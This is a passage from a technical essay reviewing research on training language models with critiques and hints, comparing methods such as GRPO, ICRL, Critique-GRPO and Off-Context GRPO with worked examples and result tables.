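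One of their examples has four doors. The first needs a code, which is the same in every episode, and opening it earns 1 point. The other three open freely. One of them, chosen at random each time, earns 2 points, and the other two lose 2 points each. The expert knows which door earns 2 points and always opens that one, so it never enters the code. A student that imitates the expert picks one of the three open doors at random and loses two thirds of a point on average. It would have done better to learn the code by trial and error and earn 1 point every time, but the expert never demonstrated that.

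In another example, the goal is at one end of a corridor and the agent starts in the middle, unable to see either end. The expert knows where the goal is and heads directly for it. A sensible agent without that knowledge would walk to one end and turn back if the goal wasn't there. The imitator instead moves left or right at random until an end comes into view. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) identifies the same difficulty: the student needs to explore, but an expert that already knows the answer has no reason to demonstrate exploration.

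The delivery charge is a small version of this problem, and Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, measured a larger one. They gave an agent 50 questions that it could answer by searching the web, with different amounts of help:

| What the agent saw | Correct | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 46% | 17.7 |
| The question and pieces of evidence | 82% | 3.5 |
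| The question, the evidence and the answer | 96% | 2.4 |

The better-informed agent was far more accurate and hardly searched. Wu and colleagues then trained a student that did not have the evidence to match a teacher that did. On a set of difficult search questions, this student averaged 30.9 turns and answered 11.8% correctly. A student trained with GRPO, rewarded only for the final result, averaged 36.1 turns and answered 12.8% correctly. The accuracy difference is too small to mean much by itself, but the drop in searching would be expected from imitating a teacher that did not need to search.

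Imitating a better-informed teacher can also work well. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, conclude from the robotics work that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it will observe in use. In one of their cases, a driving program that knew the exact position of everything around the car trained a second program that had only a camera. This worked because the images contained most of what the first program knew. In another, a robot learned to work out the hidden information from its own recent movements.

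By that rule, a student can safely learn from a critique about the price limit, since the limit is in the query. It can safely learn from a critique about the delivery charge only if training also gets it to open the delivery page. Weihs and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two kinds of learning. Their student imitates the expert when it can predict the expert's action from its own observations, and learns from rewards otherwise.

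### How much of the help comes from the answer

A reference solution to a mathematics problem contains both the reasoning and the final answer. To find out how much each contributes, Hossain and colleagues took failed attempts by two small models, cut them off at various points and had the same model continue from there with different material in its context. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the correct answer:

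| Added to the context | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full reference solution | 77% | 67% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 59% |
| Reasoning only | 51% | 50% |
| Nothing | 37% | 50% |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | 32% | 37% |

The reasoning-only row covers about 70 problems per model in which the answer appeared only in the solution's final line. Without this restriction, the figures were 59% and 57%, so a solution can reveal its answer even without its final line.

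Seeing the full reference raised the smaller model's score by 40 points over continuing unaided. The answer alone produced more than half of that gain, and the reasoning alone added about 13 points. For the larger model, the answer alone added 9 points and the reasoning alone about 1. Each model continued its own failed attempts, which may come from different problems, so these results don't cleanly isolate the effect of model size. When the smaller model continued attempts that had ended correctly, it reached the right answer 95% of the time unaided and 99% with the reference, so a critique could add little.

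The answer to a mathematics problem, unlike a customer's taste, follows from the problem itself, so a student with unlimited computing power could recover everything in the reference. The 40-point difference therefore reflects what this model could not work out in the time it had, some of which may be learnable. But the difference measures how much the reference helps a model that can read it, not how much a student would improve after training.

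Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, put that question to the test. They prepared six versions of the reference for each of several thousand mathematics problems, all with the same final answer, ranging from the answer alone (13 tokens on average) to a complete record of the reasoning (4,916 tokens). They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to match a teacher that saw one of these versions, and tested it without any reference:

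| What the teacher saw | Gain over the untrained model, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No reference | 1.8 |
| The answer to a different problem | 1.7 |
| The final answer | 2.4 |
| The complete reasoning | 2.4 |
| A polished solution | 3.1 |

Revealing more of the solution did not reliably teach the student more. More than half of the largest gain appeared with no privileged information. This was possible because the teacher also ran in a mode meant for reasoning at length before answering, while the student practised on direct answers. The polished solution's advantage of 1.3 points over no reference was no longer statistically significant once Zhang and colleagues corrected for comparing six versions. In a second model, the complete reasoning added 2 points halfway through training, but by the end every version they tested had left the model worse than when it started.

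Robert and Qader suggest that the type of information matters more than the amount. They rank the final answer as the riskiest information to give a teacher, because the student cannot reconstruct it, and feedback about specific errors as among the least risky. They warn that the evidence only partly supports this order. In one experiment they review, by Yu and colleagues, students whose teacher was given the final answer scored 59.5 on an exam benchmark, against 63.0 when the teacher got nothing extra and 71.3 when it got step-by-step hints. That teacher was a stronger model than the student, so the result may not carry over to a model that learns from itself. In another experiment they review, by Kara and Ersoy, a model learned from itself, and a critique that rewrote only the incorrect steps of its attempt led to scores about 5 points higher than a full reference solution did.

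## Training with the critique left in the prompt

The simplest way to train on critiques is to leave them in the prompt and reward the attempts that succeed. Since GRPO learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures, critiques can give it more to learn from. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both outcomes with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G,

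as Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, point out. For eight attempts at a 2% success rate, this is about 15%. If a critique raises the success rate to 50%, it is over 99%, so almost every group now produces an update. But the update improves π(y | q, c), and a user who sends only the query gets π(y | q).

### Two objectives

For an agent that will work without critiques, the right *objective*, or quantity for training to raise, is its average unaided reward:

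J = average of r(q, y), where y comes from π(y | q).

When the critique stays in the prompt, the algorithm raises a different quantity:

J_c = average of r(q, y), where y comes from π(y | q, c).

In both formulas, the reward r scores the answer against the original query, and only the context given to the model differs. The difference J_c − J is a critique gap, which training can widen without improving J.

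Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, call this mismatch the *off-context problem*. It can arise with any privileged information, or *guidance*, though their main experiments use the opening of a correct solution rather than a critique. Some methods exclude the guidance from the update so that the model does not learn to write it. These methods still optimize J_c because, as Agrawal and colleagues point out, they compute the probabilities of the remaining tokens with the guidance in the context.

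### A shortcut that works only with help

The two objectives can favour opposite policies, as a small example from Agrawal and colleagues shows. A model can handle a problem in one of two ways. The *shortcut* always succeeds when the guidance is in the prompt and never succeeds without it. The *robust* method works equally often either way, say 60% of the time. If the model takes the shortcut with probability θ, then

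J = 0.6(1 − θ) and J_c = θ + 0.6(1 − θ) = 0.6 + 0.4θ.

| Probability of taking the shortcut | Success with guidance (J_c) | Success without guidance (J) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 30% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

Suppose the model starts by taking the shortcut 20% of the time. Training on J_c would raise its success rate with guidance from 68% to 100% and lower its success rate without guidance from 48% to zero. A developer who watched only the training reward would see steady improvement. The same conflict arises for any robust success rate between 0 and 100%, not just 60%.

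In the jacket task, the shortcut might be to wait until someone mentions the price and then do what they say. The robust method would be to read the price limit in the request.

The example assumes that the model takes the shortcut equally often with and without guidance. A real model's choice can depend on whether its context contains a critique, so training might leave its unaided success rate at 48%, or raise it if what the model practises is also useful without a critique. The example shows that guided training can lower the unaided success rate, but not how often this happens.

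### Puzzles and mathematics with a critic

Song and colleagues compared the two kinds of training directly. The learner was Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques. It received the problem and the learner's attempt, and wrote up to 200 words of criticism and advice, ending with a statement that the attempt was correct or incorrect. *Multi-turn* GRPO rewarded the attempts before and after the critique, while ordinary GRPO rewarded a single attempt with no critique. The first three columns of the table give accuracy on a single unaided attempt, and the last gives accuracy on the second attempt, with a critique:

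| Task | Untrained | Ordinary GRPO | Multi-turn GRPO | Multi-turn GRPO, with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.636 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.836 |
| MATH500 | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.692 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.978 |

In Knights and Knaves, the model must work out which of five characters always tell the truth and which always lie. In Shortest Path, it must find a route through a grid with obstacles or answer that there is none. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems. In Binary Matrix, the model must find the distance from each cell of a small grid to the nearest zero.

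On the first three tasks, models trained with critiques scored about the same unaided as models given ordinary training. The largest difference was two points on Knights and Knaves, which could easily be chance with 200 test puzzles. When Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a bare statement that the answer was correct or incorrect, unaided accuracy on Knights and Knaves changed little. This suggests that the model had learned little from the content of the critiques that it could use without them.

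The reward structure may explain part of this. An episode ended as soon as the learner answered correctly, so the total reward was 1 whether it succeeded on the first attempt or after revising a wrong answer. If critiques repair 80% of failures, a correct first attempt earns only 0.2 more on average than a wrong one. The advantage of succeeding without critiques shrinks as the model gets better at using them.

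Shortest Path may be an extreme case. Song and colleagues noticed that ordinary GRPO got stuck answering "infeasible" whatever the grid. The score of a model that did this would equal the share of test grids that have no route, which could be why the two methods differ by only 0.001. If so, the multi-turn model also answered "infeasible" at first, and looked for a route only after the critic objected.

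The result was reversed on Binary Matrix, where multi-turn training produced a model that solved 95% of the puzzles unaided, against 12.5% after ordinary training. The untrained model solved only one in a thousand, so a group of eight single attempts would contain a success less than 1% of the time, giving ordinary GRPO almost no training signal at first. The untrained model was also no more successful on its second attempt, after a critique, than on its first. Perhaps the extra attempts in multi-turn training produced a few early successes, through a method that worked just as well without a critique.

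Song and colleagues do not isolate the cause of the gain. Their objective also rewarded the first attempt directly, so the gain may not have come entirely from practice with critiques. Still, rejecting multi-turn training because its objective was wrong would have produced a model that did far worse on this task without critique.

The other comparisons are mixed. Multi-turn training did slightly better on MATH500 (0.578 against 0.558) when the training problems came from a harder collection. It did worse on story writing (6.41 against 6.83 on a scale from 1 to 10) but better on a broader set of writing tasks (6.29 against 5.92).

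### Why practice with help might carry over

Some researchers deliberately train with guidance in the prompt and expect the benefit to carry over to prompts without it. Setlur and colleagues named this transfer *back-generalisation* in January 2026, in their work on PrefixRL. Qu and colleagues' POPE, from the same month, relies on the same idea. Both methods give the model the opening of a correct solution to a hard problem and train it to finish from there. The hypothesis, as Agrawal and colleagues summarise it, is that a model's attempts with guidance overlap with its attempts without it, so an update that improves the guided attempts should also improve the unguided ones.

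The jacket task shows how this could work. As before, the agent sets the price filter 90% of the time with a critique and 20% of the time without. Suppose it never succeeds unless it sets the filter. Once it has, its situation is much the same either way, and it goes on to buy a suitable jacket 60% of the time. Training with the critique improves these later steps, and the figure rises to 95%:

| | Before training | After training |
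|---|---|---|
| Success with the critique | 0.9 × 0.60 = 54% | 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 86% |
| Success without the critique | 0.2 × 0.60 = 12% | 0.2 × 0.95 = 19% |

The agent now does better without the critique, even though it was trained only with the critique in the prompt. It has learned what to do after setting the filter, as the critique advises, but training has not made it set the filter more often when unprompted. The new skill therefore helps the unaided agent only in sessions where it happens to set the filter. The gap between its performance with and without the critique also widened, from 42 points to about 67, so a widening gap does not by itself mean that the unaided agent learned nothing.

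How much of the training carries over therefore depends on how often the model, without the critique, reaches the situations it practised in. A very weak model might almost never reach them, which is one reason to expect back-generalisation to work better in more capable models.

### A test at three model sizes

Agrawal and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 3 and 1.5 billion parameters. For each model, they collected mathematics problems that it had failed in all 64 attempts, which gave 595 problems for the largest model. They then showed the model the first fifth of each reference solution, then two fifths and so on, until at least one of eight attempts succeeded.

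They trained the models with ordinary GRPO and with their own versions of three guided methods. POPE puts the opening of the solution in the prompt, and PrefixRL puts it at the start of the model's own answer. The third, BREAD, adjusts the amount of help during training. All the tests were on other problems, without guidance, and the table gives the average percentage solved in a single attempt across three sets of exam and competition questions:

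| Training | 7 billion | 3 billion | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 22.0 | 17.2 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 27.8 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
| POPE | 30.3 | 24.0 | 17.9 |
| PrefixRL | 28.4 | 23.4 | 16.4 |
| BREAD | 29.5 | 22.7 | 17.5 |

All three guided methods beat ordinary GRPO in the largest model, as back-generalisation predicts. In the smaller models, PrefixRL and BREAD scored lower than ordinary GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that larger models may be able to learn despite the mismatch between the two objectives, while smaller ones cannot. Their own method, which corrects for the mismatch, scored higher than all three at every model size.

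The evidence for an effect of model size is weak. POPE stayed ahead of ordinary GRPO throughout, although its lead shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5 and then 0.3. The results for the largest model are averages of three training runs, but each result for the smaller models comes from a single run. In the largest model, ordinary GRPO's score on one of the three sets had a standard deviation of 3.2 points between runs, enough by itself to move the overall average by about a point, which is more than most of the differences in the smaller models.

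Ordinary GRPO was also easy to beat here, because the researchers had chosen problems on which it would produce almost no successes. It raised the largest model's score by one point. Beating it shows that some of what a model learns with guidance carries over when the guidance is removed, but not that guidance was the best use of the computing time.

The POPE and PrefixRL runs also included each problem both with guidance and in its original form. Once guided practice had enabled the model to solve a problem unaided, it could start learning from those successes. Mixing in unaided attempts seems a sensible precaution for anyone who trains with critiques in the prompt.

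### Models that come to depend on hints

Other experiments showed clearer signs of dependence. In a pilot study for *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in several languages using QUESTA, an existing method that adds a fixed portion of a worked solution to each training prompt. The model earned higher rewards in training than one trained with ordinary GRPO, but did worse in tests without hints. Its answers also became longer, mostly through repetition. The shortcut example has the same pattern, with training reward rising while unaided performance falls.

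Fan and colleagues responded by making the hints fade. At step t of a period lasting T steps, the model sees this fraction of the worked solution:

½(1 + cos(πt/T)).

The model is given the whole solution at the start of training, about 85% of it a quarter of the way through, half at the midpoint, about 15% at three quarters and nothing at the end. Hints stop earlier for languages in which the model already succeeds regularly. As the hints shrink, J_c turns into J, so training ends on the objective that matters.

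An answer counted as correct only if the model had also reasoned in the language of the question. Training with fading hints scored 28.6% on one multilingual benchmark and 15.6% on another, compared with 26.3% and 13.9% for GRPO with the same language requirement and no hints. Performance dropped when the full hints were kept throughout, so fading them was useful. A critique is harder to shorten than a worked solution, but a developer could get a similar effect by leaving it out of a growing share of the attempts.

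Xia and colleagues kept the hints but changed their content by training a second model to write hints for problems on which every attempt in a group had failed. This model receives the problem, one of the failed attempts and a reference solution, so its hints are closer to critiques than the partial solutions in the other experiments are. The learner receives only the problem and the hint.

To discourage hints that do the work for the learner, they measure *hint reliance*. For a correct attempt y written with hint h, this is

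ρ = ln π(y | q, h) − ln π(y | q).

It is near zero if the model would have been about as likely to write the same attempt without the hint, and large if it would almost never have done so. Let p_h be the success rate with the hint, p the success rate without it, and ρ̄ the average reliance of the correct attempts. Xia and colleagues prove that

p ≥ p_h · e^(−ρ̄).

If the model succeeds half the time with a hint and ρ̄ is 1, its unaided success rate must be at least 18%. If ρ̄ is 5, that minimum falls to 0.3%.

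This result applies to one model at one moment and does not predict how much the model will improve if it trains on those attempts. Reliance also cannot be low when a hint greatly raises a very low success rate. If the rate rises from 1% to 50%, ρ̄ must be at least ln 50, or about 3.9. In practice, Xia and colleagues divide reliance by the length of the attempt, and the guarantee does not cover this adjusted measure. The measure is better understood as a penalty that favours some hints over others than as a guarantee that learning will transfer.

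The penalty does seem to help. The hint-writing model earns more for hints that lead to a mixture of successes and failures, and less for those with high reliance. The table gives the learner's average score on six mathematics benchmarks without hints:

| Learner | Ordinary GRPO | Hints, no reliance penalty | Hints with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.9 | 23.7 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 42.7 | 44.2 |

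The last two columns can be compared more reliably with each other than with the GRPO scores, because Xia and colleagues ran both versions themselves but took the GRPO scores from an earlier paper. Without the penalty, the learner's reliance on hints rose steadily during training, yet it still ended with higher scores than ordinary GRPO. A model can apparently become more dependent on hints while also getting better at working without them. The gain in the 3-billion-parameter model also suggests that small models can benefit from guided practice, though this result comes from a different model family and a broader set of problems.

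With the penalty, the hints became shorter and less specific. For one geometry problem, an 18-word hint suggested expressing an intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminating the parameter, and 13% of the attempts that used it succeeded. Without the penalty, a 108-word hint set up the coordinates and equations, and 38% of attempts succeeded. The hint that produces the most successes during training is therefore not necessarily the best one to train on. The same may be true of critiques, and a critic rewarded only for successful revisions could get more reward by giving the answer away.

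### An agent that keeps its critic

If an agent will always have a critic, success with critiques is the right training objective. *The Lighthouse of Language* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, called Critique-Guided Improvement. At each step, an *actor* model with 8 billion parameters proposes five actions. A critic of the same size grades each one and suggests a revision, and the actor then decides what to do. The critic learned from critiques that GPT-4 wrote with access to an expert's solution.

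The actor trained for three rounds on its successful runs. Some training examples showed a critique followed by the revised action, and others showed the successful trajectory with no critiques. Across a set of simulated science tasks, a crafting game and *WebShop*, the trained actor averaged 74.2 out of 100 with the critic's help, compared with 61.4 for the untrained actor with the same critic. After one round of training, the average was 68.5 when the training data included the examples with critiques and 50.4 when it didn't.

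These scores were all measured with the critic present. The main results include no test of the trained actor alone, so they can't show how much it had internalised. The trajectories without critiques trained the critique-free policy directly, so that policy may well have improved.

One measurement suggests that the actor still needed the advice. Yang and colleagues recorded how often it changed its proposed action after reading the critique. In the first fifth of each run, where changes were most common, this share rose by 8 to 18 percentage points as training went on, depending on the task. If the actor had absorbed the critic's advice, it would be expected to make better proposals and change them less often. But the share could also have risen because the actor became more willing to follow advice, even when its proposals were already good.

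In the same study, the original actor came to need its critic less after the researchers trained it on expert trajectories with no critiques. Its average score without the critic rose from 12.7 to 51.7, while its score with the critic barely changed, from 61.4 to 62.2. The critique gap fell from about 49 points to about 11. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that fine-tuned models struggle to use critiques, and on *WebShop* the critic slightly lowered the trained agent's score, from 76.1 to 74.7. But an agent that succeeds more often unaided leaves fewer mistakes for a critic to correct, so the gap would have shrunk even if the agent used critiques as well as before.

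## Training on corrected attempts with the critique removed

If leaving the critique in the prompt trains the wrong policy, the obvious fix is to delete the critique before training. The model still writes the corrected attempt after reading the critique, but it then learns to produce that attempt from the query alone, so the update applies to π(y | q).

Corrected attempts are worth training on because they can include solutions the model rarely finds by itself. *Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter model still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions after reinforcement learning. With step-by-step critiques in its context, the model corrected its answers to 55% of these questions. When told only that its answer was wrong, it corrected 7%, and adding the correct final answer did not help.

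### Early versions

Anthropic's 2022 paper Constitutional AI included an early version of this idea. A model answered a request, criticised its answer against a written principle and revised it. Anthropic then trained the model to give the revised answer straight away. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues did something similar with feedback written by people. Their model wrote several revisions, and they trained it on the one that best followed the feedback.

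Both used supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of every token in the chosen text. Song and colleagues describe the general method as *rejection sampling*, which trains the model only on the corrected attempts that succeed.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MulFeRL*, compared this recipe with others on a 7-billion-parameter model. The scores are averages over eight mathematics and science benchmarks:

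| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers | 32.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers corrected after a critique | 33.6 |
| GRPO, without critiques | 39.6 |
| Critique-GRPO | 42.8 |

Training on corrected answers worked slightly better than training on the model's own correct answers, but GRPO, which used no critiques, did 6 points better than either. One advantage of GRPO is that it also learns from failures. The later methods therefore include corrected attempts in reinforcement learning, so they need a rule for how much credit each one gets.

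### Why the attempts need a weight

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the policy being trained also produced the attempts. Attempts from a different policy are *off-policy*. A corrected attempt was sampled from π(y | q, c), where c is the critique, so it is off-policy for π(y | q), even though both policies use the same weights.

The standard remedy is to multiply each attempt by an *importance weight*,

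w(y) = π(y | q) / π(y | q, c).

To see why this works, take any quantity f(y), such as the reward. Its average under the critique-free policy is the sum of π(y | q) f(y) over all possible outputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by π(y | q, c) gives

sum of π(y | q, c) × w(y) × f(y),

which is the average of w(y) f(y) under the critique-guided policy. Weighted attempts made with the critique therefore have the same average as unweighted attempts made without it. The only condition is that the critique must not rule out any output that contributes to the original sum.

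In the jacket example, 100 attempts with the critique would on average look like this:

| Action | Probability without critique | Probability with critique | Weight | Attempts | Weighted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the top result | 0.70 | 0.05 | 14 | 5 | 70 |
| Set the price filter | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 90 | 20 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The last column matches the behaviour of the agent without the critique, but 70 of the 100 weighted attempts come from five real ones. If chance produced three attempts of that kind instead of five, the 70 would fall to 42. The estimate may therefore be too noisy to use, even though it is right on average.

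The noise grows with the length of the attempt because the weight of a whole attempt is the product of its tokens' ratios. On problems from a mathematics exam, Song and colleagues found that the log-probabilities with and without the critique differed by only 0.13 per token on average. Over a whole attempt, the differences added up to 142, which corresponds to a factor of more than 10^61. Practical methods therefore usually multiply each token's update by only that token's own ratio, an approximation that matters a good deal.

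### How ICRL trains the solver

ICRL, the method of Lin and colleagues, uses one model as both the *solver*, which attempts the task, and the *critic*, which comments on failures. Training on one query goes as follows.

The solver makes a first attempt and the environment scores it. If the attempt fails, the critic reads it and writes a critique. The solver then starts the task over with the query and the critique in its context, but not the failed attempt. The solver gets one such revision in the main experiments. The program repeats this session several times for each query.

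Next comes the removal. The program deletes the critique from the record of the revised attempt and calculates how probable each token would have been without it. The weight of token t is

w_t = π(y_t | q, earlier tokens) / π(y_t | q, c, earlier tokens).

Suppose the critique told the solver to cool an apple in the fridge. Once the solver is at the open fridge, the next token of its command might have probability 0.90 with or without the critique. Its weight is 0.90/0.90 = 1, so it counts fully in training. The token that first sent the solver to the fridge might have probability 0.80 with the critique and 0.02 without it. Its weight is 0.02/0.80 = 0.025, so it barely counts.

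A weight is greater than 1 when the solver chooses a token that the critique made less likely. Opening the top result in the jacket example would have a weight of 14. Lin and colleagues cap weights at 2 so that a few such tokens cannot dominate an update.

The last step is to calculate advantages separately for the solver and the critic. The solver earns the task reward, while the critic earns a reward when its critique leads to a better attempt, so their scores are not comparable. Suppose that all eight first attempts fail and four of the eight revisions succeed. The solver's group contains 16 attempts with an average reward of 0.25, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The critic's group contains eight critiques, with an advantage of +1 for the four that led to a success and −1 for the other four. In ordinary GRPO, the eight failed first attempts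 would provide no training signal because their rewards are all equal.

In a successful revision, the ordinary token at the fridge gets a push of 1.73 × 1 = 1.73, while the token that sent the solver there gets 1.73 × 0.025, or about 0.04. As Lin and colleagues intend, the weight avoids training the solver to act on advice it will not have. But the advice was to go to the fridge, so ICRL mostly teaches the solver to carry out the rest of the task from there, and teaches the decisive step of going there only slowly.

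In the revisions, Critique-GRPO, by Zhang and colleagues, instead gives more influence to tokens the model currently finds improbable, so that the model learns faster from successful but unfamiliar steps. The method generates revisions only when every first attempt at a query has failed. It then adds a selection of them, preferring correct ones, to the first attempts and compares every reward with the average for the combined group.

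### ICRL's results

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, by each method and tested it without a critic:

| Test | GRPO | Critique-GRPO | ICRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 82.5 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| Shopping (*WebShop*), success rate | 71.5 | 73.5 | 76.0 |
| Average of four search benchmarks | 33.0 | 36.4 | 37.5 |
| Overall agentic average | 52.8 | 56.6 | 57.8 |

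The overall average covers seven scores, two of which come from *WebShop*, its success rate and its average reward. The untrained model averaged 21.5.

Training on corrected attempts improved unaided performance by 4 to 5 points over GRPO. Some of this gain may not come from the critiques, because every failure in ICRL leads to another attempt, which gives the model more practice on each query. A method that uses no critiques but gradually raises the number of turns the agent may take reached 54.8. ICRL's lead over Critique-GRPO is small, at 1.2 points, and Lin and colleagues do not report the variation between training runs.

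The ICRL paper also reports scores with individual parts of the method removed. Across the household, shopping, search and mathematics tests, the full method averaged 69.8, compared with 67.8 without the token weight and 68.4 without the separate advantages. The token weight raised scores on all four kinds of task, by between 1.1 and 3 points.

GRPO averages 63.8 on the same four tests, so ICRL without the weight kept about two thirds of full ICRL's improvement over GRPO. By this measure, the corrected attempts contributed more than the weight that adjusts for where they came from. Critique-GRPO, which treats unfamiliar tokens in the opposite way, averages 68.4, slightly above ICRL without the weight.

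### What the weight does to successes and failures

Agrawal and colleagues use the same ratio in their Off-Context GRPO, which corrects for training with the opening of a reference solution. They also prove how it changes the balance between successes and failures.

Let p be the success rate without guidance and q (here a number, not the query) the success rate with it. Multiplying an attempt's guided probability by its weight gives its unguided probability. Over all the attempts that succeed with guidance, the unguided probabilities add up to p and the guided probabilities add up to q, so the average weight of a guided success is p/q. The same argument for failures gives (1 − p)/(1 − q).

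If guidance raises the success rate from 0.02 to 0.5, the average weight is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 for a success and 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 for a failure, so a failure counts 49 times as much as a success. In the jacket example, if the agent succeeds exactly when it sets the filter, the average weight is 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 for a success and 0.8/0.1 = 8 for a failure.

These are averages, and individual successes can differ widely. Agrawal and colleagues imagine a model proving a standard inequality about vectors. If the hint gives only the starting expression and the model works out the rest, the proof might have been nearly as likely without the hint, so the proof's weight is close to 1. If the hint outlines the whole proof and the model copies it, the weight is close to 0.

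*Beacon* (2026), a method for agents that reason about images by writing code, applies the same correction to training with hints. It removes the hint from the prompt of the policy it is training but keeps the hint in the denominator of the ratio to stabilise training.

### Why an exact correction adds nothing on average

The weight makes the guided attempts statistically equivalent to unguided ones. That is its purpose, but it has an awkward consequence.

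Write ∇ ln π(y | q) for the change in the model's weights that most increases the log-probability of y. Training without critiques follows, on average, the gradient

∇J = sum of π(y | q) × r(y) × ∇ ln π(y | q).

Training on critique-guided attempts with exact weights follows

sum of π(y | q, c) × [π(y | q) / π(y | q, c)] × r(y) × ∇ ln π(y | q).

The guided probabilities cancel, leaving the first expression. This is true for every critique, good or bad, so the average update is the same as it would be without a critique.

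If the model never succeeds without a critique, π(y | q) is zero for every successful output, so the sum is zero. A language model rarely assigns an output a probability of exactly zero, but the average update is still tiny when p, the probability of unaided success, is tiny, because the sum equals p times the average of ∇ ln π(y | q) over unaided successes. This is true however often the critique leads to success.

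When p is close to zero, updates from failures cannot help much on average, although Agrawal and colleagues suggest that failures can still provide an update. The probabilities of all outputs must add up to 1, so the average of ∇ ln π(y | q) over all unaided outputs is zero, and the failures' share of that average must cancel the successes' share. With p = 0.02 and q = 0.5, successes and failures each contribute half the average update, and both halves are proportional to p. If p were zero, every output would be a failure and their contributions would cancel out.

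An exactly corrected method can still beat ordinary training, because each update uses only a few samples, and with p = 0.02 most groups of unaided attempts contain no success. In the best case, where every guided success has the same weight of 0.04, guided attempts estimate the unaided success rate with 49 times less variance. Each success then contributes a smaller signal, but successes occur much more often. If the weights are very uneven, the variance can be much higher than with unaided attempts, as in the jacket example.

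The other possible source of gains is that practical methods only approximate the exact correction. Suppose an attempt has 100 tokens, one with a weight of 0.025 and the rest with a weight of 1. An exact correction would multiply the whole attempt's contribution to training by 0.025, whereas a token-level correction applies that weight to one token and trains on the other 99 in full. The model therefore learns what to do in a situation it seldom reaches unaided, which an exact correction would mostly leave out. Clipping, caps and dividing by the group's standard deviation also make practical methods inexact.

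### What happened on very hard problems

The experiments by Agrawal and colleagues come close to the case where p is zero, since they chose problems that the model had failed 64 times. When they later tested the untrained models on these problems, between 0.3% and 1.2% of attempts succeeded. The table gives the percentage solved in one unaided attempt after training. POPE is the uncorrected method that puts the opening of the solution in the prompt:

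| Model size (parameters) | Untrained | Ordinary GRPO | POPE | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.7 | 1.0 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| 3 billion | 0.3 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

The result for the 3-billion-parameter model fits the argument about averages. The model learned barely more about these problems from guidance with the correction than from GRPO, but much more from uncorrected training. The result for the largest model fits less well, because the corrected method did nearly as well as POPE. The corrected method's gain over GRPO there must have come from lower variance or from departures from an exact correction.

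On new problems, the order changed, and the corrected method beat POPE by 1.2 to 1.5 points at every model size. It averaged 31.7 with the largest model, 25.2 with the middle one and 19.4 with the smallest. Some of what the models learned with POPE may have been specific to the training problems, but the results for the two smaller models come from single runs.

The method did less well when the help was more like a critique. In a separate comparison on the largest model, ordinary GRPO averaged about 28.5 on the same three test sets. Corrected training averaged 28.4 with a fixed hint for each problem, and a self-correction version averaged 28.8. A version that adjusted the hints during training averaged 30.3. Its hints began with comments on the model's failed attempts, then revealed more of the reference solution if the comments were not enough.

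### Dropping the weight

Song and colleagues leave the weight out. After a critique, the model makes a second attempt, and training treats that attempt as an answer to the original query. They call the method self-distillation, although it differs from the kind in which a student matches a teacher's probabilities. Here the model learns from the text of its second attempts, in proportion to

advantage = second-attempt reward − average first-attempt reward.

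They add a small amount of ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts.

Without the weight, a token that the critique made likely gets full credit. If the first attempts always fail and the second always succeed, all second attempts have an advantage of 1, and training amounts to imitating the critique-guided policy. The update no longer vanishes when the model never succeeds unaided, so this method can teach the model to go to the fridge. But the update is biased, and can also teach the model to act on information it will not have. The best the model can do then is again an average over the critiques it might have received.

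The trained model solved 80.2% of the Knights and Knaves puzzles unaided, more than twice the share solved by models trained with ordinary GRPO or with the critique left in the prompt. On Shortest Path it scored 83.0%, also more than twice GRPO's score, but on MATH500 it scored 54.8%, only about two points above GRPO.

The content of the critiques seems to have mattered. When Song and colleagues replaced them with a statement of whether the answer was correct, the same method did worse on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves. This is better evidence of internalisation than a higher score alone, because only the content of the feedback differed.

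*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a filter in place of the importance weight, which favours attempts the model could have made without help. The model first attempts a problem unaided, then again with a hint or feedback. The program keeps a guided answer for training only if it scores higher than every unaided attempt from that round.

### Why the baseline matters

The *baseline* is the amount subtracted from the reward. GRPO would normally compare second attempts with one another, which causes problems when the critiques work too well.

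If each second attempt succeeds with probability 0.95, all eight in a group succeed about 66% of the time (0.95^8). In those groups the model learns nothing from its corrected attempts, even though it may still fail every time without a critique.

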